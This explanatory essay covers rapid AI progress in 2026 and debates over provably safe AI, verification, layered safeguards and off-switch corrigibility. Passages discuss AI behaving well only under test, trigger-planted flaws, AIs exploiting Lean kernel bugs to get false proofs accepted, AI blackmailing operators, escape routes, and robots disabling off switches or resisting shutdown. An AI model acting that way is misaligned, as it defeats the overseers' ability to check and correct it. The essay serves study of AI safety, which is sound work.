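In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof required an argument rather than a single well-chosen example. OpenAI published it in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in the proof assistant Lean that the models had completed a day after finding the proof. The theorem implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

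Experts hadn't ruled out such results, but many had expected them to take longer. In 2025 LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the most confident quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave 30% or less. Neither of the problems above is among the seven, but the estimates give an idea of how much the experts disagreed only a year earlier.

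Mathematics, however, suits AI unusually well. A proof is either right or wrong, a computer can often check it within minutes, and a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. A model can therefore attempt a theorem thousands of times, which isn't possible in work such as surgery, where a failed attempt can harm a patient.

### Predicting world events

People still roughly match AI in at least one demanding contest. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions about future events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reported that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

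Forecasts can eventually be checked, as mathematics and code can, but the answer may take months to come. Good forecasting also requires judgment about politics and people, which one might expect machines to lack. AI's tie with human forecasters is therefore evidence against the idea that AI progress is limited to mathematics and code. It's also hard to see why AI would stop improving at forecasting once it has matched people.

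### Checkable work and open-ended work

Almost none of the people who follow AI closely now deny that it is improving quickly. They disagree about whether skill at tasks whose results can be checked will carry over to everything else, and how soon.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives one of the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it couldn't have both. In August, the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. If it happens, Good's intelligence explosion becomes a real possibility. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027.

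METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed the group's mind. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have been surprising, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't properly check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is a serious one by people who saw the evidence, but it is a limited basis for predicting a date.

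Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. If this gap persists, a graph of AI's performance on checkable tasks will be a poor guide to when AI can take over research.

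Current training methods are a reason to expect such a gap. Much of AI companies' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. This works well when a computer can score each attempt immediately, but less well for choosing a research direction, because people may need two years to judge the choice and may still disagree.

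Several tests support Kapoor and colleagues. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

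*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style extrapolations with results OpenAI and Google had published for AI on work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks differ from METR's, so some of the gap may come from the way each measures success. A constant gap would also mean only a delay. If horizons double every 3.6 months, AI would reach any given horizon on real work about 18 months after reaching it on the benchmark. Naam's more damaging finding is that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October, because the horizon on real work was lengthening more slowly than the extrapolated one.

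However, AI's current limits have lately been a poor basis for long-range forecasts. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too. AI may also be able to speed up its own development without being good at every open-ended task, because much of AI research can be checked, for example by measuring whether code runs faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days, and the company aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. For now, people at OpenAI still need to set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

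Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations will set the pace of change more than AI's abilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet rather than to a new species. AI might find a promising drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials would still take years. Such delays are a good reason to doubt that all diseases will vanish soon after superintelligence arrives, but a weak reason to doubt that it will arrive, because slow trials don't make AI worse at finding drugs. A company that uses AI on its own research also doesn't need a regulator to approve each new idea, though it still has to wait for chips and power stations.

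People could also choose to slow the work down, the exception that Lifland and colleagues allow for. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

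## What "provably safe" means, and why some demand proof instead of tests

If AI could overtake people at most work within a few years, someone has to decide what evidence of safety to require before running such a system. Some researchers will accept only a mathematical proof, while others think careful testing and several layers of protection are enough. They can easily misunderstand each other, because people use "provably safe" for guarantees of very different strength, and sometimes for guarantees about different properties.

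### Safe, beneficial and true to specification

Take a hospital pump that gives patients a painkiller through a drip. Its maker specifies that it must never deliver more than 10 milligrams in any hour.

If a nurse connects the pump to a small child, it could stay within that limit and still kill the child, because the maker set the limit for adults. A pump that never delivers anything also meets the specification. It is safe but does not relieve pain. A pump that gives a large adult 10.1 milligrams breaks the specification without harming anyone.

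A proof about the pump can show only that it meets its specification. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities that more than 100 people discussed at a conference that April, uses the standard engineering term "verification" for this kind of check. It uses "validation" for checking whether the specification itself is right, so doctors have to validate the pump's limit by judging whether 10 milligrams is sensible. Russell's phrase "provably beneficial" is also a stronger claim than "provably safe", since a machine that is switched off can be safe without benefiting anyone.

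### From tests to proofs

Tests provide the weakest kind of guarantee. Engineers run the pump's software on 10,000 cases they have thought of, and it never exceeds the limit. They now know how it behaves in those cases, but can only guess about the rest.

If they instead draw the cases at random from the conditions in which hospitals will use the pump, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most 3 uses in 10,000.

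The next kind of guarantee holds only in the limit. Suppose a program tries the pump's possible settings in random order and would try every one if it ran for ever. It would eventually find any setting that causes an overdose, but if it has found none after a week, nobody can say how strongly that suggests the pump is safe. This guarantee still ranks above a statistical bound, which at least gives a number today, because the search would eventually cover every setting, however rarely it comes up in practice.

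A sound upper bound on the probability of failure is stronger than a statistical bound. Engineers might derive, from the pump's design and the failure rates of its parts, that the chance of an overdose is at most one in a million per year. "Sound" means that the true figure can't be higher if the assumptions hold. A statistical bound can be wrong even when its assumptions hold, because the engineers may have drawn a lucky sample.

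The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers every case, like the one for the sorting routine. If its assumptions hold, the probability of failure is zero.

### What a clean record is worth

The statistical bound comes from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, we look for the value of p at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

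    (1 − p)^n = 0.05
    p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a drug kills none of the 3,000 patients in a trial, we can be 95% confident that it kills at most about one patient in 1,000.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is slightly generous, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. The record supports 95% confidence only that the car averages no more than three failures per million miles.

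Showing that a system fails at most once in a billion trials takes about three billion trials without a failure. Even at that failure rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail about once a day. The tests would take 95 years at one trial per second, but a thousand copies of a program could finish them in five weeks, so the number of trials alone doesn't rule out testing software to this standard.

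Making the trials resemble the conditions of use is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may start driving more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them, and then the million miles would no longer be good evidence of safety. An AI might also notice features that occur only in tests and behave well only when they are present. OpenAI had people examine ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

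Those users were trying to break it, so they weren't a random sample. Suppose someone has hidden a flaw that appears only when a message contains a particular string of eight letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so three billion random tests have a 1.4% chance of finding the flaw, while the person who planted it can trigger it with one message.

### A framework for guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues, 17 researchers who include Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, wrote their paper to describe what a better guarantee would require. They call the family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". By their Definition 3.1, a system belongs to it if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They add three conditions:

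1. The specification reflects how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.
3. The world model covers every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution.

Now suppose an AI sets the dose on the hospital pump. The world model describes how a dose changes the amount of drug in the patient's blood. The specification sets a maximum level for the drug, and perhaps a maximum chance of exceeding it. Before the pump acts, the verifier uses the model to check that the AI's proposed dose meets the specification. If nobody knows whether the patient has already taken another painkiller, a cautious model allows for the possibility that she has.

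Without a world model, the verifier could check the AI's commands to the pump, such as whether a dose is no more than 10 milligrams, but not what happens to the patient.

The AI can remain a black box in this arrangement, because the guarantee concerns its output. People can also monitor the world while the system runs and disable the AI if their model of it turns out to be wrong. Some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't be safely switched off without a trustworthy backup.

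How much the guarantee is worth depends partly on the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Test templates that a program fills in at random |
| 4 | An automated attacker that adapts its inputs to the system's responses |
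| 5 | The same, but the attacker also looks at the system's internal states |
| 6 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | The same, but the search starts where trouble seems most likely |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much the search has yet to cover |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

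They set the threshold for strong guarantees at level 8. But a system can meet their definition of "guaranteed safe" with a guarantee that holds only in the limit, which belongs to level 6 or 7.

A level 10 proof is easier to read than a level 9 proof, but no more certain. They think level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people need to understand only the checker, not the proof. But the scale measures only how well the verifier does its job, taking the world model as given. If the model is wrong about how children absorb the drug, a level 10 proof could be less useful than a level 2 test that includes children.

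### When the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues deal with this in a footnote. Suppose that someone has proved a system safe for n steps relative to a world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then we should believe that the system will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and the system takes a million steps:

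    (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. Over that time, a flawless proof and a model that is almost never wrong together assure only a 37% probability of safety.

The proof can guarantee only a 37% chance of safety, though the actual chance may be higher because many errors in a model are harmless. To guarantee 99% over the same million steps, ε would have to be about one in 100 million. The formula also requires the chance of an error to stay below ε at each step, whatever happened in the earlier steps. If we know only the average chance at each step, errors could be distributed in a way that lowers the guarantee to 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

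The paper suggests running a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. If operators split the million steps into a hundred periods, each period has a 99% guarantee. But these guarantees multiply, so the figure for all hundred periods is still 37% unless people find and correct the model's errors between periods.

Somebody also has to find out what ε is. If they do it by observing how often the model goes wrong, they are still relying on testing, and by the 3/n rule they need about 300 million observations without an error to support a figure of one in 100 million. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, made a similar complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said the framework moves the problem without solving it, because its users must still convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the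 time working out directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They are right, and people can also reuse a good model. Once pharmacologists have tested a model of how a drug spreads through the body, all pump makers can use it, whereas they learn little about one pump by testing another.

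### The argument that only proof will do

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Stephen Omohundro go further than the framework does. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling. Their argument has four premises:

1. If no proof exists that a computer system is safe, there is some way to make it unsafe.
2. A sufficiently capable AI may well find that way.
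3. If the AI is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit what it finds.
4. An adversary can fake or manipulate every other sort of evidence, so people can fully trust only an explicit proof.

They base the first premise on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is not the theorem Lucas used. The completeness theorem states that anything true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a system can't be proved safe from the axioms, it is unsafe in some situation consistent with them.

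If the axioms describe a computer completely and the computer is safe, then a proof of its safety exists. A computer has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could list every state it can reach, and if none is unsafe, the list is a proof. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Every proof that a system is safe might be too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that there is a flaw. The axioms may also be too weak. If the axioms for a bank vault don't rule out people walking through walls, nobody can prove that the vault is secure, even though no burglar can walk through its walls.

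The second premise is plausible, though a flaw can exist and still be too hard to find, even for an adversary much smarter than we are. Banks depend on ciphers that nobody has proved unbreakable. Tegmark and Omohundro use cryptography as a model for their approach, and parts of their plan rely on cryptographic signatures. Yet most security proofs in cryptography show only that breaking a system is as hard as solving some mathematical problem. Nobody has proved that those problems are hard, so a plan that relies on such proofs already falls short of certainty.

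The third premise is close to a definition of malice. Problems with the fourth emerged in the summer of 2026. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, but an adversary only needs to get a checker to accept one.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel accepted the proof and listed no axioms for it. So did Nanoda, a separately written checker. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a flaw in the kernel, and de Moura submitted a fix the same day. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), Nanoda didn't have this flaw, but Kumar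 had exploited an unrelated one in it at the same time. De Moura expected more such cases: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another false proof that Lean accepted. The security company found the problem while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to review code. This time the fault was in one of Lean's functions, not in the kernel. The function gave a different answer when compiled than its logical definition did, and that contradiction lets a user prove anything. Listing the proof's axioms in Lean would have revealed an extra one, which in effect assumes that the compiler can be trusted.

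Developers fixed both problems within days. A small checker is also far easier to secure than a whole AI system. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one that takes only 300 lines of Python, although the software that runs those lines is much longer. So a checked proof is still better evidence than almost anything else, but it isn't the absolutely trustworthy evidence that the fourth premise requires, especially when the adversary writes the proof.

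### Attacking the assumptions

Even if the checker is perfect, an adversary can try to make one of the proof's assumptions false. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for instance, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the contents of the next row, which can let an attacker in even when the program has no errors.

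Tegmark and Omohundro respond by extending the proofs to the hardware. They propose chips that detect tampering and erase their secret keys in response. They also propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal specification before a machine carries it out. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would make only sequences that came with a proof of safety. They expect AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail the people in charge of dangerous equipment, so they also want contracts to govern who can change the rules.

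They grant that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any piece of hardware, and that a device that disables itself when attacked gives attackers a way to disable it. Each extension also requires new assumptions about the sensors and the factory. Andrew Dickson asks in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* how a buyer would know that the synthesiser on the bench is the one the proof describes. Somebody would have to take it apart to check, and keep inspecting it afterwards.

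Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to check the lander's software, but that didn't guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

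Partial proofs could be less useful against an adversary than the Mars figures suggest, because the hazards of a Mars landing aren't deliberate, whereas an adversary would concentrate on whatever the proofs leave open. They could also be more useful, because an AI in a data centre can act only through software and the people who deal with it, at least at first. Proofs that the software has no holes would close one of its two main routes out.

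### Could imperfect layers be enough?

Suppose three safeguards stand between an AI and some disaster, and each lets one attack in a hundred through. If they fail independently, one attack in a million gets past all three. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same calculation for a car that detects obstacles with several different sensors. But if the same attacks fool all three safeguards, one in a hundred still gets through. Safeguards made of similar AI models might well share a weakness.

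The number of tries matters too. An adversary who can try a million times has a 63% chance of getting through even three independent safeguards. If people detect and stop the attacks after the first hundred tries, the chance falls to about one in 10,000. This partly supports Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), which argues that detection is more important than prevention and that humanity can survive a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours.

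Tegmark disagrees. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he said that against a superintelligent adversary "trying is not enough", because some harms, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, need to happen only once. Detecting such an attack after it succeeds is too late. The chance of success must therefore be extremely small, but proof isn't necessarily the only way to achieve that. Independent layers of safeguards can also make the chance small if the adversary gets few tries. However, nobody has a good way to measure how independent safeguards are against an opponent cleverer than their designers.

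Engineers have made bridges much safer without formal proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theoretical understanding later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers did this with calculations, generous safety margins and inspections. The example is good evidence for using explicit models, but it doesn't show that formal proofs are necessary.

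Few people insist on proof alone. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend several layers of defence and a mix of low-effort and ambitious methods. Song and colleagues also organised their research priorities around layered defences, and the committee that planned their document included Tegmark and Russell. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification as one method among several.

### Who has to show that a system is safe

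Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, above some level of risk or capability, the company that builds an AI system should have to show that the system is safe, rather than others having to show that it is dangerous. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already have to do this. The company would also have to state its assumptions so that regulators and the public could challenge them.

Tegmark wants to make it illegal to build AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds. He compares building it without them to selling a drug without knowing how many patients will suffer side effects. The comparison is sensible, but drug regulators rely on trials, which give statistical bounds. It therefore supports requiring developers to provide numbers, but not accepting only proofs.

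Tegmark also thinks that people could meet a strict standard by not deploying the most powerful neural networks. In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, he said that if Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, nobody would put Bengio in the rocket to steer it. People would ask him to write the method as a program and then verify the program. Tegmark wants to treat AI the same way.

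Much of the economy may not fit this approach. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, David Dalrymple guessed that 5% to 12% of economic output comes from tasks that people could specify tightly enough to have a single correct answer. He thinks a superintelligence locked in a box could safely supply such answers because it would have no room to hide anything else in them. A company that did only those tasks would give up most of what AI could earn.

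Dalrymple, who until recently ran a British research programme based on the framework, still considers guaranteed safe AI technically feasible. In 2022 he estimated it would take five to ten years, which he now thinks is too late for it to be the main protection against a dangerous superintelligence. He hopes instead that well-behaved AIs will use proofs to show each other that they can be trusted, and then defend people against the rest. He puts the chance of doom below 5%, partly because recent models have struck him as wise, though he says he can't pass that evidence on to anyone else.

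Others want to stop building until the evidence exists. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (October 2025), the Future of Life Institute published a statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, September 2026) renewed the call and urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

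The statement puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build superintelligence, but it doesn't require a mathematical proof. Scientists could reach a consensus based on tests, theorems or both. Dalrymple agrees that the safest course is not to build superintelligence, but he no longer expects governments to agree on a slowdown. China is trying to make its own advanced chipmaking machines, and he thinks this alone has removed the incentive to wait.

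## Proofs that a machine learning our preferences would benefit us

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that begin with a safety specification, which somebody has to write correctly. Russell would rather build machines that learn our preferences from us.

Russell starts from three principles:

1. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those values are.
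3. It learns about them from the choices that people make.

The second principle is unusual because engineers normally give a machine an objective that it treats as correct, as Wiener's bottle factory does. A factory that followed Russell's principles would treat the owner's order for more bottles as evidence of what he wants, and it would treat any later protests the same way.

### Learning what someone wants

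Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. In 1998 Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses this by looking for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. For example, a household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning can infer that she values coffee.

A robot that learns by watching a person make coffee shouldn't learn to seek coffee for itself, but that is easy to prevent by having it maximize her reward instead. A harder problem is that someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't teach the robot much. She doesn't show it where the spare coffee is, or what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hotplate. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as if she were alone, but a person who knows that a robot is learning from her has a reason to slow down and explain.

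Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore described the situation as a game for two players, a person and a robot. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It consists of:

    S                  the possible states of the world
    A_H, A_R           the actions open to the person and to the robot
    T                  the chance of each next state, given both actions
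    θ                  the person's preferences, which only she knows
    R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)  the reward, which is the same for both players
    P₀                 the starting probabilities of each state and each θ
    γ                  how much a reward counts if it comes one step later

Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both know P₀. The robot gets the same reward as the person, but it doesn't know θ, so it has to work out from her actions what will earn a reward.

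In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and I assume that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely initially. If θ is 0.52, she would make two paperclips if she were working alone, because they are worth slightly more. The robot would conclude that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 more, for a total value of 47.84. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. A person who plays the game well will therefore teach the robot her preferences, even though teaching isn't part of the rules.

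### The off-switch theorem

Russell's best-known result is a reply to Omohundro's argument that a capable machine would disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action whose value to a person, U, may be negative. The person knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

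A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. So the three choices are worth, on average:

    acting:          E[U]
    switching off:   0
    waiting:         E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. The average payoff from waiting is therefore at least as high as that from either of the other two choices. If the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

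Suppose U is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60:

    acting:          (−40 + 60) / 2 = 10
    waiting:         0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

The action has a 60% chance of doing good, averaging 30 units, and a 40% chance of doing harm, averaging 20 units. By waiting, the robot avoids the harm, which raises the expected value by 8 units (40% of 20).

Uncertainty about U changes the robot's behaviour only because the person's decision carries information about U. Suppose that lightning, rather than a person, switches off a waiting robot 40% of the time, whatever U is. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot does better to act at once. A machine that can't learn anything more about its objective can behave exactly as if its objective were the average of all the possible ones.

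Russell calls a robot provably beneficial if a person can expect a higher reward with it than without it, whatever her reward function is. A robot that waits for a rational person to allow or block its action comes close to this, because she gets the action's value, U, when it is good and loses nothing when it is bad. But whether the robot waits depends on its own beliefs about U and about her. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that an AI might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what we actually prefer.

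### People who make mistakes

Now let the person make the wrong decision with probability p. When she errs, she blocks the good actions and allows the harmful ones, which is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8 on average:

    waiting:         (1 − p) × 18 + p × (−8) = 18 − 26p

When p is more than 8/26 (about 31%), this falls below 10, the value of acting, so the robot does better not to ask.

Sometimes we would want a robot to ignore attempts to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a robot that wrongly thinks of adults as toddlers would ignore them too. And if a robot is certain that U, the value of its action to the person, is 10, it has no reason to wait for approval from anyone who might err even once in a thousand times. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches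 the same conclusion in a related model, where a robot dealing with a less than fully rational person will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

People err less when more is at stake, which makes waiting more valuable. In a common model, she allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, she errs in about 14% of cases in the example above, but mostly when U is close to zero. Waiting is still worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 if she erred just as often whatever the stakes. The model is less reassuring about large mistakes on important questions, which people do make, especially when somebody is trying to mislead them.

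For this kind of person, and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting over the best alternative:

    advantage = σ² × (average rise in her chance of allowing, per unit of U)
                − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The more uncertain a robot is about our preferences, the more reason it has to wait. Designers could therefore make it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

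### Errors in the machine's starting beliefs

The theorem also requires the robot to start with sensible beliefs. Suppose U is really −20, but the robot is sure that U is between 5 and 60. When the person reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that she is making a mistake.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a small programming error can cause this. A robot chooses between a safe option, worth 1 to a person, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and both are equally likely, so the risky option either gains 2 or loses 50. In one robot out of ten, the code has a plus sign where the minus should be. The faulty robot values the risky option at 2 or 54, both better than 1, so although it is still uncertain about θ, it takes the risky option whatever she tells it.

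In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ = 1. This lowers her average payoff by 2.5, more than she can gain in all the other cases. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. If engineers instead hard-code the robot to obey, she can ask for the safe option and shut the robot down if it heads for the risky one. Her payoff is then 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth, or 0.9 on average.

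Even this fails if the robot can get round the switch. Engineers might offer it a large reward for shutting down, but then robots that work properly would shut down too. Carey also tried making shutdown worth exactly as much to the robot as carrying on. That worked when avoiding the switch left the robot slightly worse off, but failed when it left the robot slightly better off.

In principle, a robot that started with some doubt about everything that could matter would avoid the problem. Carey replies that no computer could reason through all possible worlds and values, so engineers will use approximations that may contain errors. He prefers a small shutdown module that people can verify and that works even if the rest of the program is wrong. That is a sensible use of formal verification, though someone still has to make sure the robot has no reason to remove the module.

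Including the true preferences among the possibilities a machine considers isn't always enough either. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who build one of two shapes out of blocks. For the shape she wants, the only efficient next move is a block at the side. For the other shape, the side and the top are equally good. If the robot assumes that she acts as if alone, a block at the side is only two-to-one evidence for her shape. A robot that began 70% sure of the wrong shape is still 54% sure of it after that move, so it builds the wrong one. A block on top would only make it more confident in the wrong shape. Once the robot is more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, she can't make any move that stops it from building that shape.

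The robot can solve this problem by expecting her to teach. If she had wanted the other shape, she would have put the block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side must mean she wants this one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that, for a certain class of games, this reasoning reveals what the person wants in a single step. Critics worry about what happens when people aren't trying to teach. The two researchers reply that even then, a robot designed this way responds more to what people do, which gives people more control.

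### Preferences that behaviour doesn't reveal

A chess player who loses her queen early probably wanted to win and blundered, but her moves are also consistent with wanting to lose the queen and playing perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this observation into a theorem. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. A robot sees only the actions. They suppose that it already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so that watching her for longer can't help. Even then, every reward function fits her behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. Three of the combinations are very simple:

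- She has no preferences and just does what she does.
- She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly *irrational* and wants to do anything but what she does.

Scientists usually choose the simplest of the explanations that fit the data equally well. Doing so here makes the problem worse, because the three explanations above are likely to be simpler than the truth, which has to describe both a person's real wants and her real biases. Another false explanation is about as simple as the truth. It reverses everything she wants and assumes that she always aims for the opposite of what she wants, which adds little more than two minus signs to the true explanation. A robot that accepted this reversed explanation would work against what she really wants.

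Yet people constantly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour, such as that a person who screams with her hand on a stove dislikes what is happening. Engineers could build assumptions like these into a machine. The theorem therefore doesn't make Russell's programme impossible, but it does mean that somebody has to choose the assumptions, and leaving one out could do as much harm as an omission in a specification written by hand.

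*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. If he was right, there may be no true utility function for the machine to estimate, and making it uncertain about which one a person has doesn't help. One response is to change the mathematics so that preferences can be incomplete, meaning that a person may rank neither of two options above the other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for such models. The simple off-switch proof would then need revising, because it assumes that a person can always say whether an action is better than doing nothing.

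### After the machine has learned

A machine that learns from us may eventually gain little by asking us. In the example with mistakes, waiting is worth 18 − 26p. If the robot can discover U in some other way, it can act when U is positive, switch itself off when U is negative, and get the full 18, which is more than it would get by asking someone who sometimes errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

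MIRI made this a general objection to Russell's approach. *Problem of fully updated deference* adds that a machine can foresee what it will learn. If it expects to know enough later to do better without us, it has a reason to resist being shut down now. To prevent this, designers might try to make it believe that our behaviour will never reveal our preferences. But then it would also learn nothing from seeing us reach for the off switch, so it would have no reason to defer.

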